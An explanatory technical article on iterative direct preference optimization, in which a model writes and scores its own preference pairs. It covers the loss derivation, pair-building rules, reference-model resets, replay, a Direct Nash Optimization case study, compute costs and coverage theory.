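# Iterative DPO on self-generated preference pairs: how it works, how it fails, and whether the pairs stay informative

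## What is direct preference optimization, and what changes when the model writes its own pairs?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training shifts probability towards the better answer and away from the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT and Claude. In their version, somebody collects the comparisons before training begins. In iterative DPO, the model itself writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and a better and a worse answer become a new pair. The model trains on these pairs and then repeats the cycle, each pass of which is called a round.

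Iterative DPO uses the same mathematics as DPO on a fixed dataset, and the formulas show much of what goes right or wrong in it.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible answer $y$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

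$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The language model being trained is called the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Because these products are very small, calculations use their natural logarithms, measured in nats. Adding 1 nat to a log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

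Teaching a model to follow instructions usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token of every demonstration gets the same weight. Developers can therefore express a judgement of quality only by choosing which answers to include, and they have no way to mark an answer as bad.

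Preference pairs have one. A pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). People also tend to find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one. Turning their picks into a training signal takes some assumption about where preferences come from, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

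$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

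A reward model is a network fitted to such comparisons. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the collected pairs.

### Deriving the loss

RLHF in its classic form then lets the policy generate answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to maximize

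$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward text where the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm for this maximization, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates expected reward) and needs fresh samples at every step.

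Rafailov and colleagues avoided all this by starting from a known fact: the maximization has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$, the partition function, simply makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

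$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of an answer's probability to its rival's by $e^5$, about 148.

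Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ from this formula, because $Z(x)$ sums over every answer the model could conceivably give. But the formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most likely:

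$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z=\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is how much higher an answer's log-probability is under the policy than under the reference model, in nats. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the answer's implicit reward. The implicit margin, $z$, is how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. An answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its implicit reward is too. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) later worked out this token-level reading in full.

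The derivation is exact, but it assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO would also need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and every answer to be sure of reaching the optimum. With realistic data, the implicit reward is less reliable on text unlike its training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO policies and separate reward models on the same preferences, using base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The implicit rewards and the separate reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. On pairs from other sources, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the separate reward model on average and 7%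 less accurate in the worst case.

### What one training step does

Differentiating the loss gives a product of two factors, a weight and a direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-z)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big].$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight scales the update. It approaches $\beta$ when the implicit margin is strongly negative, meaning the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and zero when the margin is large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can cause the model to produce degenerate text.

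Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, and the policy starts out identical to the reference model. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 nats relative to the reference, making it about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$. The last row of the table shows the same pair after far more training.

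| Stage | Chosen, change in nats | Rejected, change in nats | $z$ | Loss | $\sigma(-z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After some steps | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| After many steps | +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

So a pair becomes less informative as the policy learns it, because its weight shrinks. In the last row the weight is less than a tenth of its original value, although at $\beta=0.1$ this takes a gap of 30 nats. A pair can also be uninformative because its chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same text. Their gradients then nearly cancel, so the pair contributes little even at full weight.

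The loss uses the order of the two answers but discards how much better the scorer rated the chosen one. It also doesn't require the chosen answer to become more likely, because $z$ depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer had lost 1 nat and the rejected one 6, every number in the middle row would be the same.

### Who writes the answers

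In the original DPO recipe, a model generates the answers for its own pairs, but only once. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two answers per prompt from the reference model and asking people to choose between them. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiments, they used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released, with answers from an unidentified large model. No matching fine-tuned model was available, so they first fine-tuned a smaller model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data.

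With a fixed dataset, DPO may train the policy to distinguish between answers it would rarely produce, because the loss compares whichever two answers are in the pair, even if another model wrote both. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticized ordinary DPO on these grounds in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*: developers collect the preferences before training, never update them, and often take the answers from a different model.

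Data of this kind are offline. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current policy. Iterative DPO only approximates the on-policy case, because the policy changes during a round while the pairs stay fixed, but Wang and colleagues still count it as on-policy. Papers define "online" differently. Xiong and colleagues use it only for training that keeps querying the true source of preferences, usually people, so they count a loop that grades new answers with a frozen reward model as offline. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for any variant that generates preference data during training.

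When the model writes its own pairs, the DPO loss stays the same. The first change is that training needs a scorer again. DPO was attractive because it needed no separate reward model, but the new answers have no human labels, so a trained reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks answers has to rank them. The scorer's mistakes then enter the training data.

Each new round also requires choosing a reference model. Xiong and colleagues keep the original one throughout. Others use the policy from the end of the previous round, which weakens the overall KL penalty. If the scorer's reward $r$ stays fixed and every round reaches its optimum, the first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, the second gives $\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and $T$ rounds give the same policy as a single round with $\beta/T$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$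 therefore have the same optimal policy as one round at about 0.033. Xiong and colleagues warn that with this approach the estimated reward ends up dominating the final policy. Moving the reference also resets every implicit margin to zero at the start of a round, including the margins of pairs that the policy learned long ago.

### The first iterative versions

Two groups arrived at iterative DPO in December 2023. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) named it in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, where they built it as a comparison for a different loss they were proposing. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 human preference pairs, then had it answer 20,000 further prompts four times each. A fixed reward model picked the best and worst of each four answers to form a new pair. A second training run, on the old and new pairs together, raised the win rate against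 OpenAI's older Davinci-003 model from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three random seeds. Their own loss reached 54.7%. The gain from iterative DPO is modest, and it is clearly confounded because the second run also had many more prompts to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues reached the same loop from theory, by asking how a learner should gather preferences when its dataset covers the possible answers poorly. Their main experiment gave offline and iterative DPO the same number of labels. Offline DPO got all its pairs in advance, while the iterative version got 25,000 in advance and 52,000 more on answers generated over three rounds. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the iterative version reached an average reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final grades, which favors any method that fits it closely. With GPT-4 as an outside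 judge on 100 prompts, the iterative model won 42, lost 13 and tied 45.

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues removed the external scorer in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, graded its own answers on a five-point scale and then trained on the resulting pairs, 3,964 in the first DPO round and 6,942 in the second. Its instruction following improved in both rounds, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not. A month later, Guo and colleagues shortened the cycle to a single training step. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), at each iteration of their method the current model produces two answers and a separate language model picks the better one.

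Iterative DPO is still in use. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes Guo's version as one of the simplest and most widely used forms of on-policy DPO, and *LegalDrill* (2026) builds on iterative DPO to teach small models legal reasoning. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, but proposes an offline substitute because generating and grading new answers every round is resource-intensive. But for mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result, much of the field has turned to reinforcement learning directly on verified answers.

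### Two yardsticks

Most of the evidence on iterative DPO comes from two kinds of test. The usual test of general instruction following is AlpacaEval 2, in which a model answers 805 prompts and GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of these comparisons the model wins. Yuan and colleagues report raw win rates of 9.94% before any DPO, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two.

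Raw win rates can mislead because the judge tends to favour long answers. Many scorers have the same bias, so a model can raise both its score and its win rate by writing longer answers. The length-controlled win rate, designed by Yann Dubois and colleagues, corrects for this. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length, then estimates the win rate the model would have had if both answers had been equally long. Xiong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between the corrected figure and human annotators. After three rounds, one of their 7-billion-parameter models had a raw win rate of 30.49% and a length-controlled one of 24.17%, and they suspect that their reward model had favoured length. Raw figures like Yuan's are therefore hard to compare with corrected ones.

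Scores on this scale are often low for small models, and differences of a few points matter. Lin and colleagues started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a length-controlled win rate of 5.88%. Ordinary DPO raised it to 10.09%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.86% when a separately trained reward model did the scoring, but only to 11.13% when the DPO policy's own implicit reward was used.

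GSM8K, the standard test in the reasoning experiments, needs no judge. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2021 as a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 1,319 reserved for testing. Each problem takes a few steps of arithmetic and has a single number as its answer, so a program can mark a response by comparing its final number with the solution. The score is the percentage correct. The same check can score responses during training, which makes GSM8K convenient for studying iterative DPO without the influence of a judge's preferences. However, because the check covers only the final number, a response can pass with faulty reasoning. Today's leading models solve nearly all of the problems, so a gain on GSM8K is mainly evidence about the smaller and older models in these experiments.

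## How does one round turn samples into training pairs?

In more detail, a developer running iterative DPO works through these steps:

1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. Sample N answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the answers.
4. Select pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.
5. Filter out pairs that are useless or suspect.
6. Train on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss.
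7. Go back to step 1 with the retrained policy.

Published recipes share this order but differ at almost every step. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) covers general chat and scores responses with a reward model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) covers math problems that a model solves using a Python interpreter, so a program can check the final answers.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a more unusual recipe to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as film titles containing the word "Hates". The policy writes a description of a feature, and another model writes four texts that fit the description. The score is the feature's strongest response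 to any of these texts. After two DPO rounds, 58% of new texts written from the policy's descriptions strongly activated the feature on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 34% for the kind of descriptions the policy had first learned to imitate. This test closely resembles the training score, though He and colleagues used different prompts for the two. When they repeated the training on another model with four random seeds, the result varied by only about one percentage point.

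### Prompts and samples

The chat and mathematics recipes both start with 60,000 prompts and use a different third in each of three rounds. Using new prompts each round reduces the risk of overfitting to a few questions, but the prompts eventually run out, and one third may be harder than another.

He and colleagues compared reusing prompts with using fresh ones, though their prompts were features to be described. One version used 10,000 features for supervised fine-tuning and another 5,000 for both DPO rounds, sampling new descriptions each round. The other version used 5,000 features for fine-tuning and a different 5,000 in each DPO round. The version that reused features did better, but He and colleagues attribute this mainly to its having twice as much supervised data, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reuse itself.

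The sampling temperature $T$ controls how varied the answers are. A model gives every possible next token a raw score $s_i$ and picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$. At $T=1$ it samples from its ordinary distribution, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. *RLHF Workflow* takes half its samples at 1.0 and half at 0.7. The mathematics recipe takes 30 samples per problem at 1.0, but 10 of them come from the previous round's model. This adds variety but makes a third of the answers slightly off-policy.

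More samples widen the score gap between the best and worst answers. If scores followed a normal distribution, the gap would average 1.1 standard deviations with two samples, 2.3 with five and 3.5 with sixteen. More samples also raise the chance of getting a right answer to a hard problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one right answer in five tries and a 79% chance in thirty.

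### Scores

A reward model rates each answer separately, so eight answers take eight evaluations. A scorer that only compares two answers would need 28 comparisons to cover every pair. This is one reason *RLHF Workflow* gives for using a reward model. Another is that it's easy to subtract a length penalty from a numerical score. A language model acting as judge can rate all the answers in one query, but each rating may then depend on the other answers.

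An answer checker only sorts answers into right and wrong. In *Building Math Agents*, the model sometimes reached a memorized final answer after faulty reasoning. The recipe therefore discards right answers where the model ignored an error from its last piece of code. It then pairs a random right answer with a random wrong one. Each round yields 15,000 to 20,000 pairs from about 20,000 problems. Some problems yield no pair, partly because the model never solves them.

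### Two rules applied to the same answers

Suppose the prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and a judge rates five answers from 0 to 6.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Explains that the Moon turns once per orbit because Earth's gravity slowed its spin | 6 |
| B | Gives the same explanation, with a digression on how the Moon formed | 5 |
| C | States that the Moon turns once per orbit, but not why | 4 |
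| D | Mentions gravity, but claims that the Moon doesn't rotate | 2 |
| E | Explains the phases of the Moon instead | 1 |

The best-against-worst rule produces one pair, A over E. A gap rule might instead use every answer that scores at least 5 as a chosen answer and pair it with each answer that scores at least 2 points lower. That produces five pairs: A over C, A over D, A over E, B over D and B over E.

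The pair A over E mostly teaches the policy to answer the question, while A over C also teaches it to give the cause, a finer distinction that best-against-worst misses. But the gap rule gives this prompt five times as much weight as a prompt with a single pair, and it would produce no pairs from a prompt whose best answer scored 4. Best-against-worst would still produce a pair there, with a mediocre answer as the preferred one.

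A recipe from He and colleagues instead pairs the best answer with the highest-scoring one that is at least 15% worse, which would give A over B here. *G-Zero* (2026) has the policy answer each question with and without a hint, then keeps the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps. Some recipes also limit the number of pairs when a rule can produce many. *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) allows at most 20 of each type, so that no type dominates.

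Filtering then removes pairs the model would learn little from. *RLHF Workflow* drops a pair if its two answers are identical, and the best-against-worst recipe in *BEACON* (2025) skips a prompt if all 16 answers get the same score. He and colleagues also skip a feature if even the best description barely activates it, because the chosen answer would be a bad example.

### What carries over to the next round

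A developer can choose whether to carry over each of three things from one round to the next: the policy's weights, the reference model and the old pairs.

Xiong and colleagues restarted training from the original weights each round. *RLHF Workflow* continues from the previous round's weights while keeping the original model as the reference. This change halved the training time with no visible loss in performance.

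Resetting the reference each round lets the policy move further from its starting point, since $T$ rounds then have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/T$, as the previous section showed. In *Building Math Agents*, resetting gave better results on test problems similar to the training data, but the paper suggests that a fixed reference may do better on unfamiliar tasks. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) also argues for resetting. If the policy has learned to produce answers that the original model almost never gave, the implicit margin on a new pair can be large before training on it begins, which leaves the pair with almost no weight in the loss. Resetting brings the margin back to zero.

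However, resetting also removes the anchor that a fixed reference provides. A compromise is to blend the latest policy $\pi_t$ with the original $\pi_0$, using a reference proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$. A value of $\alpha=0$ means a fixed reference and $\alpha=1$ a full reset. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the policy settles at

$$\pi_\infty\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta(1-\alpha))}.$$

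With $\alpha=0.9$, this equals one round at a tenth of the original $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, the policy keeps moving until the highest-scoring answer has all the probability.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this blend for Identity Preference Optimization, a close relative of DPO, without assuming a fixed reward. They proved that with a full reset, the policy collapses onto one answer when preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking. When preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the policy can oscillate instead. They reached the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. But their experiments simulated up to 3,000 rounds on sets of four answers. Most recipes run only two or three rounds on a real language model, so they stop well before total collapse.

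*TPMM-DPO* (2026) implements a version of the compromise by merging the current and earlier policies, using learned weights, to form the next reference.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of continuing each round from the last checkpoint on real language models. They gave a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the last checkpoint, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. The loop was deliberately simplified, with no scorer to rank the answers. The reference model was always the round's starting checkpoint, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference.

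Reusing old pairs, or replay, can stop a policy from returning to mistakes it has already unlearned, but those pairs contain answers from an older policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, mixed original data with freshly sampled pairs in different proportions and found that no single proportion suited both Llama 3.2 and Phi-3. Too much training on early data can also do lasting harm. In the same study, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained for 200 passes over one small batch never caught up in mathematics, even after normal training on the rest of the data.

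### A full example: Direct Nash Optimization

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop unusually completely. It independently re-implements Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method. DNO's theory doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its target is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. The practical version is iterative DPO with particular rules for building pairs, and the theory's guarantees don't apply to it.

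Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds. They split 63,967 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three parts and used one part per round. For each prompt, the policy generated five answers at temperature 0.7, and GPT-4o, the teacher, generated a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six in one query on a 0-to-6 rubric that gave a point for each criterion met, such as relevance, correctness and concision.

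They select pairs with the gap rule from the Moon example, with one exception. If a student's answer (one written by the policy) beats the teacher's, a gap of 1 point is enough, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. If the teacher's answer to the Moon question scored 5, it would add three pairs to the earlier five: the teacher's answer over D, the teacher's answer over E, and A over the teacher's answer.

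The gap in rubric scores is meant to bring the practical method closer to the theory. The exact algorithm trains towards a graded preference between two answers, while the DPO loss treats the chosen answer as a certain winner. This simplification distorts less when one answer is clearly better, although a wide gap is only a rough sign of that.

Each training set also included replayed pairs, up to 30% of the previous round's set and 15% of the one before that. Training made one pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$. The previous round's final weights served as both the starting point and the reference model.

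The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent. The older GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, and the last column shows results for a separate model that Tsai and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing answers.

| Policy and opponent | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama against GPT-4o | 31.71 | 39.01 | 41.57 | 45.32 | 37.02 |
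| Llama against older GPT-4 | 49.64 | 61.44 | 64.87 | 70.18 | 66.40 |
| Mistral against GPT-4o | 6.77 | 9.94 | 13.62 | 18.44 | 7.05 |
| Mistral against older GPT-4 | 18.40 | 33.62 | 38.67 | 38.20 | 23.27 |

Llama made over half of its gain against GPT-4o in the first round. By the end it scored above the 41.40% that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model nearly nine times its size, reached against GPT-4o. Mistral improved against GPT-4o in every round, but stopped improving against the older GPT-4 after the second round.

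These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had several roles. It wrote the teacher answers, rated the candidates, judged the final test and was one of the two opponents in it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sounding more like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the smaller Llama reached 40.13% against GPT-4o, a gain 62% as large as the original. This shows the loop can work with a different rater, but GPT-4o was still the judge. Tsai and colleagues also have no record of which model wrote the teacher answers in that run.

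The experiments all date from 2024, and each configuration was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Switching between two learning rates alone changed the win rate against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. Llama's answers grew longer in every round. The scores aren't comparable with those in other papers because the judge and opponents differ from the usual ones in AlpacaEval 2.

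### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Tsai and colleagues also changed parts of the procedure one at a time, using Llama and a slightly different training setup. The figures below are percentage win rates against GPT-4o after three rounds.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples | 43.90 | 41.77 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97 | 40.91 |
| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.17 | 41.99 |
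| Only pairs where the teacher's answer scores higher | 37.98 | 38.62 |
| No replay | 35.00 | 41.61 |
| One sample | 44.90 | 39.68 |
| Three samples | 45.96 | 41.37 |
| Seven samples | 44.15 | 38.75 |

Removing the teacher's answers lowered the length-controlled win rate by about 7 points, to almost exactly the level of offline DPO. Always treating the teacher's answer as the better one did even worse, probably because this sometimes trains the policy against its own answers when they are better.

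These conclusions are less secure because the raw win rates barely changed when Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher or always preferred its answers. The full procedure also produced the longest answers in this set of comparisons, at 5,324 characters on average. So most of its advantage depends on the statistical correction for length, which nobody has validated for answers this long.

The evidence for replay is somewhat stronger, though it still comes from comparing two single runs. The run without replay started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so it shouldn't be compared with the full procedure in the table, which started from a different model. A run from the same starting point with replay scored 44.92% length-controlled and 45.14% raw. Without replay, those scores were 9.9 and 3.5 points lower, and both scores against the older GPT-4 were lower too.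 Tsai and colleagues suspect that the policy returned to behaviors that training on earlier pairs had discouraged, but they didn't check its answers for those behaviors.

In the DNO experiments, the number of samples made little difference. Going from one sample to five increased the number of pairs from 6,733 to 68,524, and the amount of training grew with it, but the length-controlled win rates stayed within 2.1 points of each other and showed no trend. He et al. also found fairly stable results with 2, 6 or 10 candidate descriptions per feature. However, even the one-sample version of DNO had a teacher's answer to compare with the policy's. A loop without a teacher can't form any pair from a single sample, and may benefit more from extra ones. In a separate set of runs, changing the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 points also had a small effect, at most 2.4 points.

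### What a round costs

Each DNO round took about 11 to 14 hours on four A100 GPUs. Generating the answers took three to four hours, rating them about two, and training six to eight. The full three-round run took 35 to 45 hours and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Each prompt needed roughly two calls, one to write the teacher's answer and one to rate all six answers. Rating each answer separately would have taken about 384,000 calls for the ratings alone.

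In *SAEExplainer*, by contrast, building the pairs takes longer than training. With a policy of 8 or 9 billion parameters on one A100, each round takes three to four hours for the pairs and about one hour for training. Scoring is slow because a separate model must write texts for every candidate description, and those texts must then be run through the model under study. When sampling and scoring take most of the time, generating fewer answers saves more time than speeding up training. *BEACON*, for example, starts with three samples per prompt and draws more only when they seem worth the extra computation, up to a limit of 16.

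## What does sampling afresh each round gain, and what mismatch remains?

Developers generate and score new samples in every round to reduce distribution shift, the difference between the answers in the training data and the answers the policy would write. A fixed dataset trains the policy on answers it would rarely give, and it can miss the policy's own mistakes. For example, if the policy tends to round too early in arithmetic but no answer in the dataset does, no pair discourages the habit. The shift also grows as training changes the policy. Even if the policy wrote every answer in the dataset, those answers then come from an older version of it.

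### What a fixed set of answers leaves open

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how far the data determine the trained policy. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers in the data. Suppose the data contain two answers, A and B, and the loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. A policy that gives them 80% and 20% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 8% and 2% and puts the other 90% on answers nobody has rated. The RLHF objective behind DPO would score these two policies differently, because its KL penalty covers every possible answer.

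They also derived the effect of a single training step. Let $p(y)$ be how often answer $y$ appears in the pairs, $P(y)$ its true average chance of beating its opponents there, and $P_\theta(y)$ the chance that the policy's implicit rewards assign to it. For a small step,

$$\text{change in the implicit reward of } y\;\propto\;p(y)\,\big[P(y)-P_\theta(y)\big].$$

Training makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy implies, and less likely if it wins fewer. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the policy implies 90%, even though it usually wins. If an answer never appears in a comparison, its probability doesn't change.

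This formula treats answers as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters to compute all their probabilities. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed, while an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely. Training on a fixed dataset can therefore change the probabilities of answers it doesn't contain, but only through this kind of spillover.

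Sampling from the current policy makes $p(y)$ large for the answers the policy gives most often, which also matter most for its behaviour. It does little for an excellent answer that the policy almost never gives. Such an answer can benefit only if earlier rounds make it, or something like it, common enough to appear in later samples.

### How coverage can improve from round to round

Coverage measures how informative one policy's samples are about another policy, here the ideal one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* defines it using features, a list of numbers describing each answer. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of these features when policy $\pi$ answers the same prompt repeatedly. The coverage of the target policy $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

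$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi).$$

This means the target's answers vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones in every direction of feature space. A lower $C$ is better. If the target's answers differ in whether they cite evidence, but the current policy's answers almost never cite any, $C$ is large. Few pairs then contrast an answer that cites evidence with one that doesn't, so the policy learns little about the value of citing it.

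Write $r_k$ for the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and $C(r)$ for the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. With $n$ pairs per round, the paper proves a bound of the form

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $a$ collects constants and a logarithmic factor. A better policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and brings the policy closer still.

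The table compares sampling new pairs each round with sampling the same total number of pairs from the starting policy alone. For illustration, we assume that the bound holds with equality, the starting distance is 3, $a/n=1/200$, and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a general upper limit on coverage.

| Batches used | Distance, fresh samples | Distance, all from starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
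| 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.71 |

A developer who samples only from the starting policy would need more than 330 batches to reach 0.078. With fresh samples, progress slows by the fourth round because coverage is already close to 1, its best value, and only larger batches would help.

In general, if the starting distance is at most $R$, offline DPO needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, so poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor.

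The proof needs strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the scorer must reproduce them exactly. The policy and the target must each be the original model reweighted by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$ for some $\theta$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed. The target's answers must vary in every feature direction, and coverage must worsen with distance in a fairly regular way. Each round must find the exact minimum of the DPO loss, with the original model as the reference. A neural network changes its features as it learns, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the models in this section. The offline figure is also a worst case, built around an especially unhelpful starting policy.

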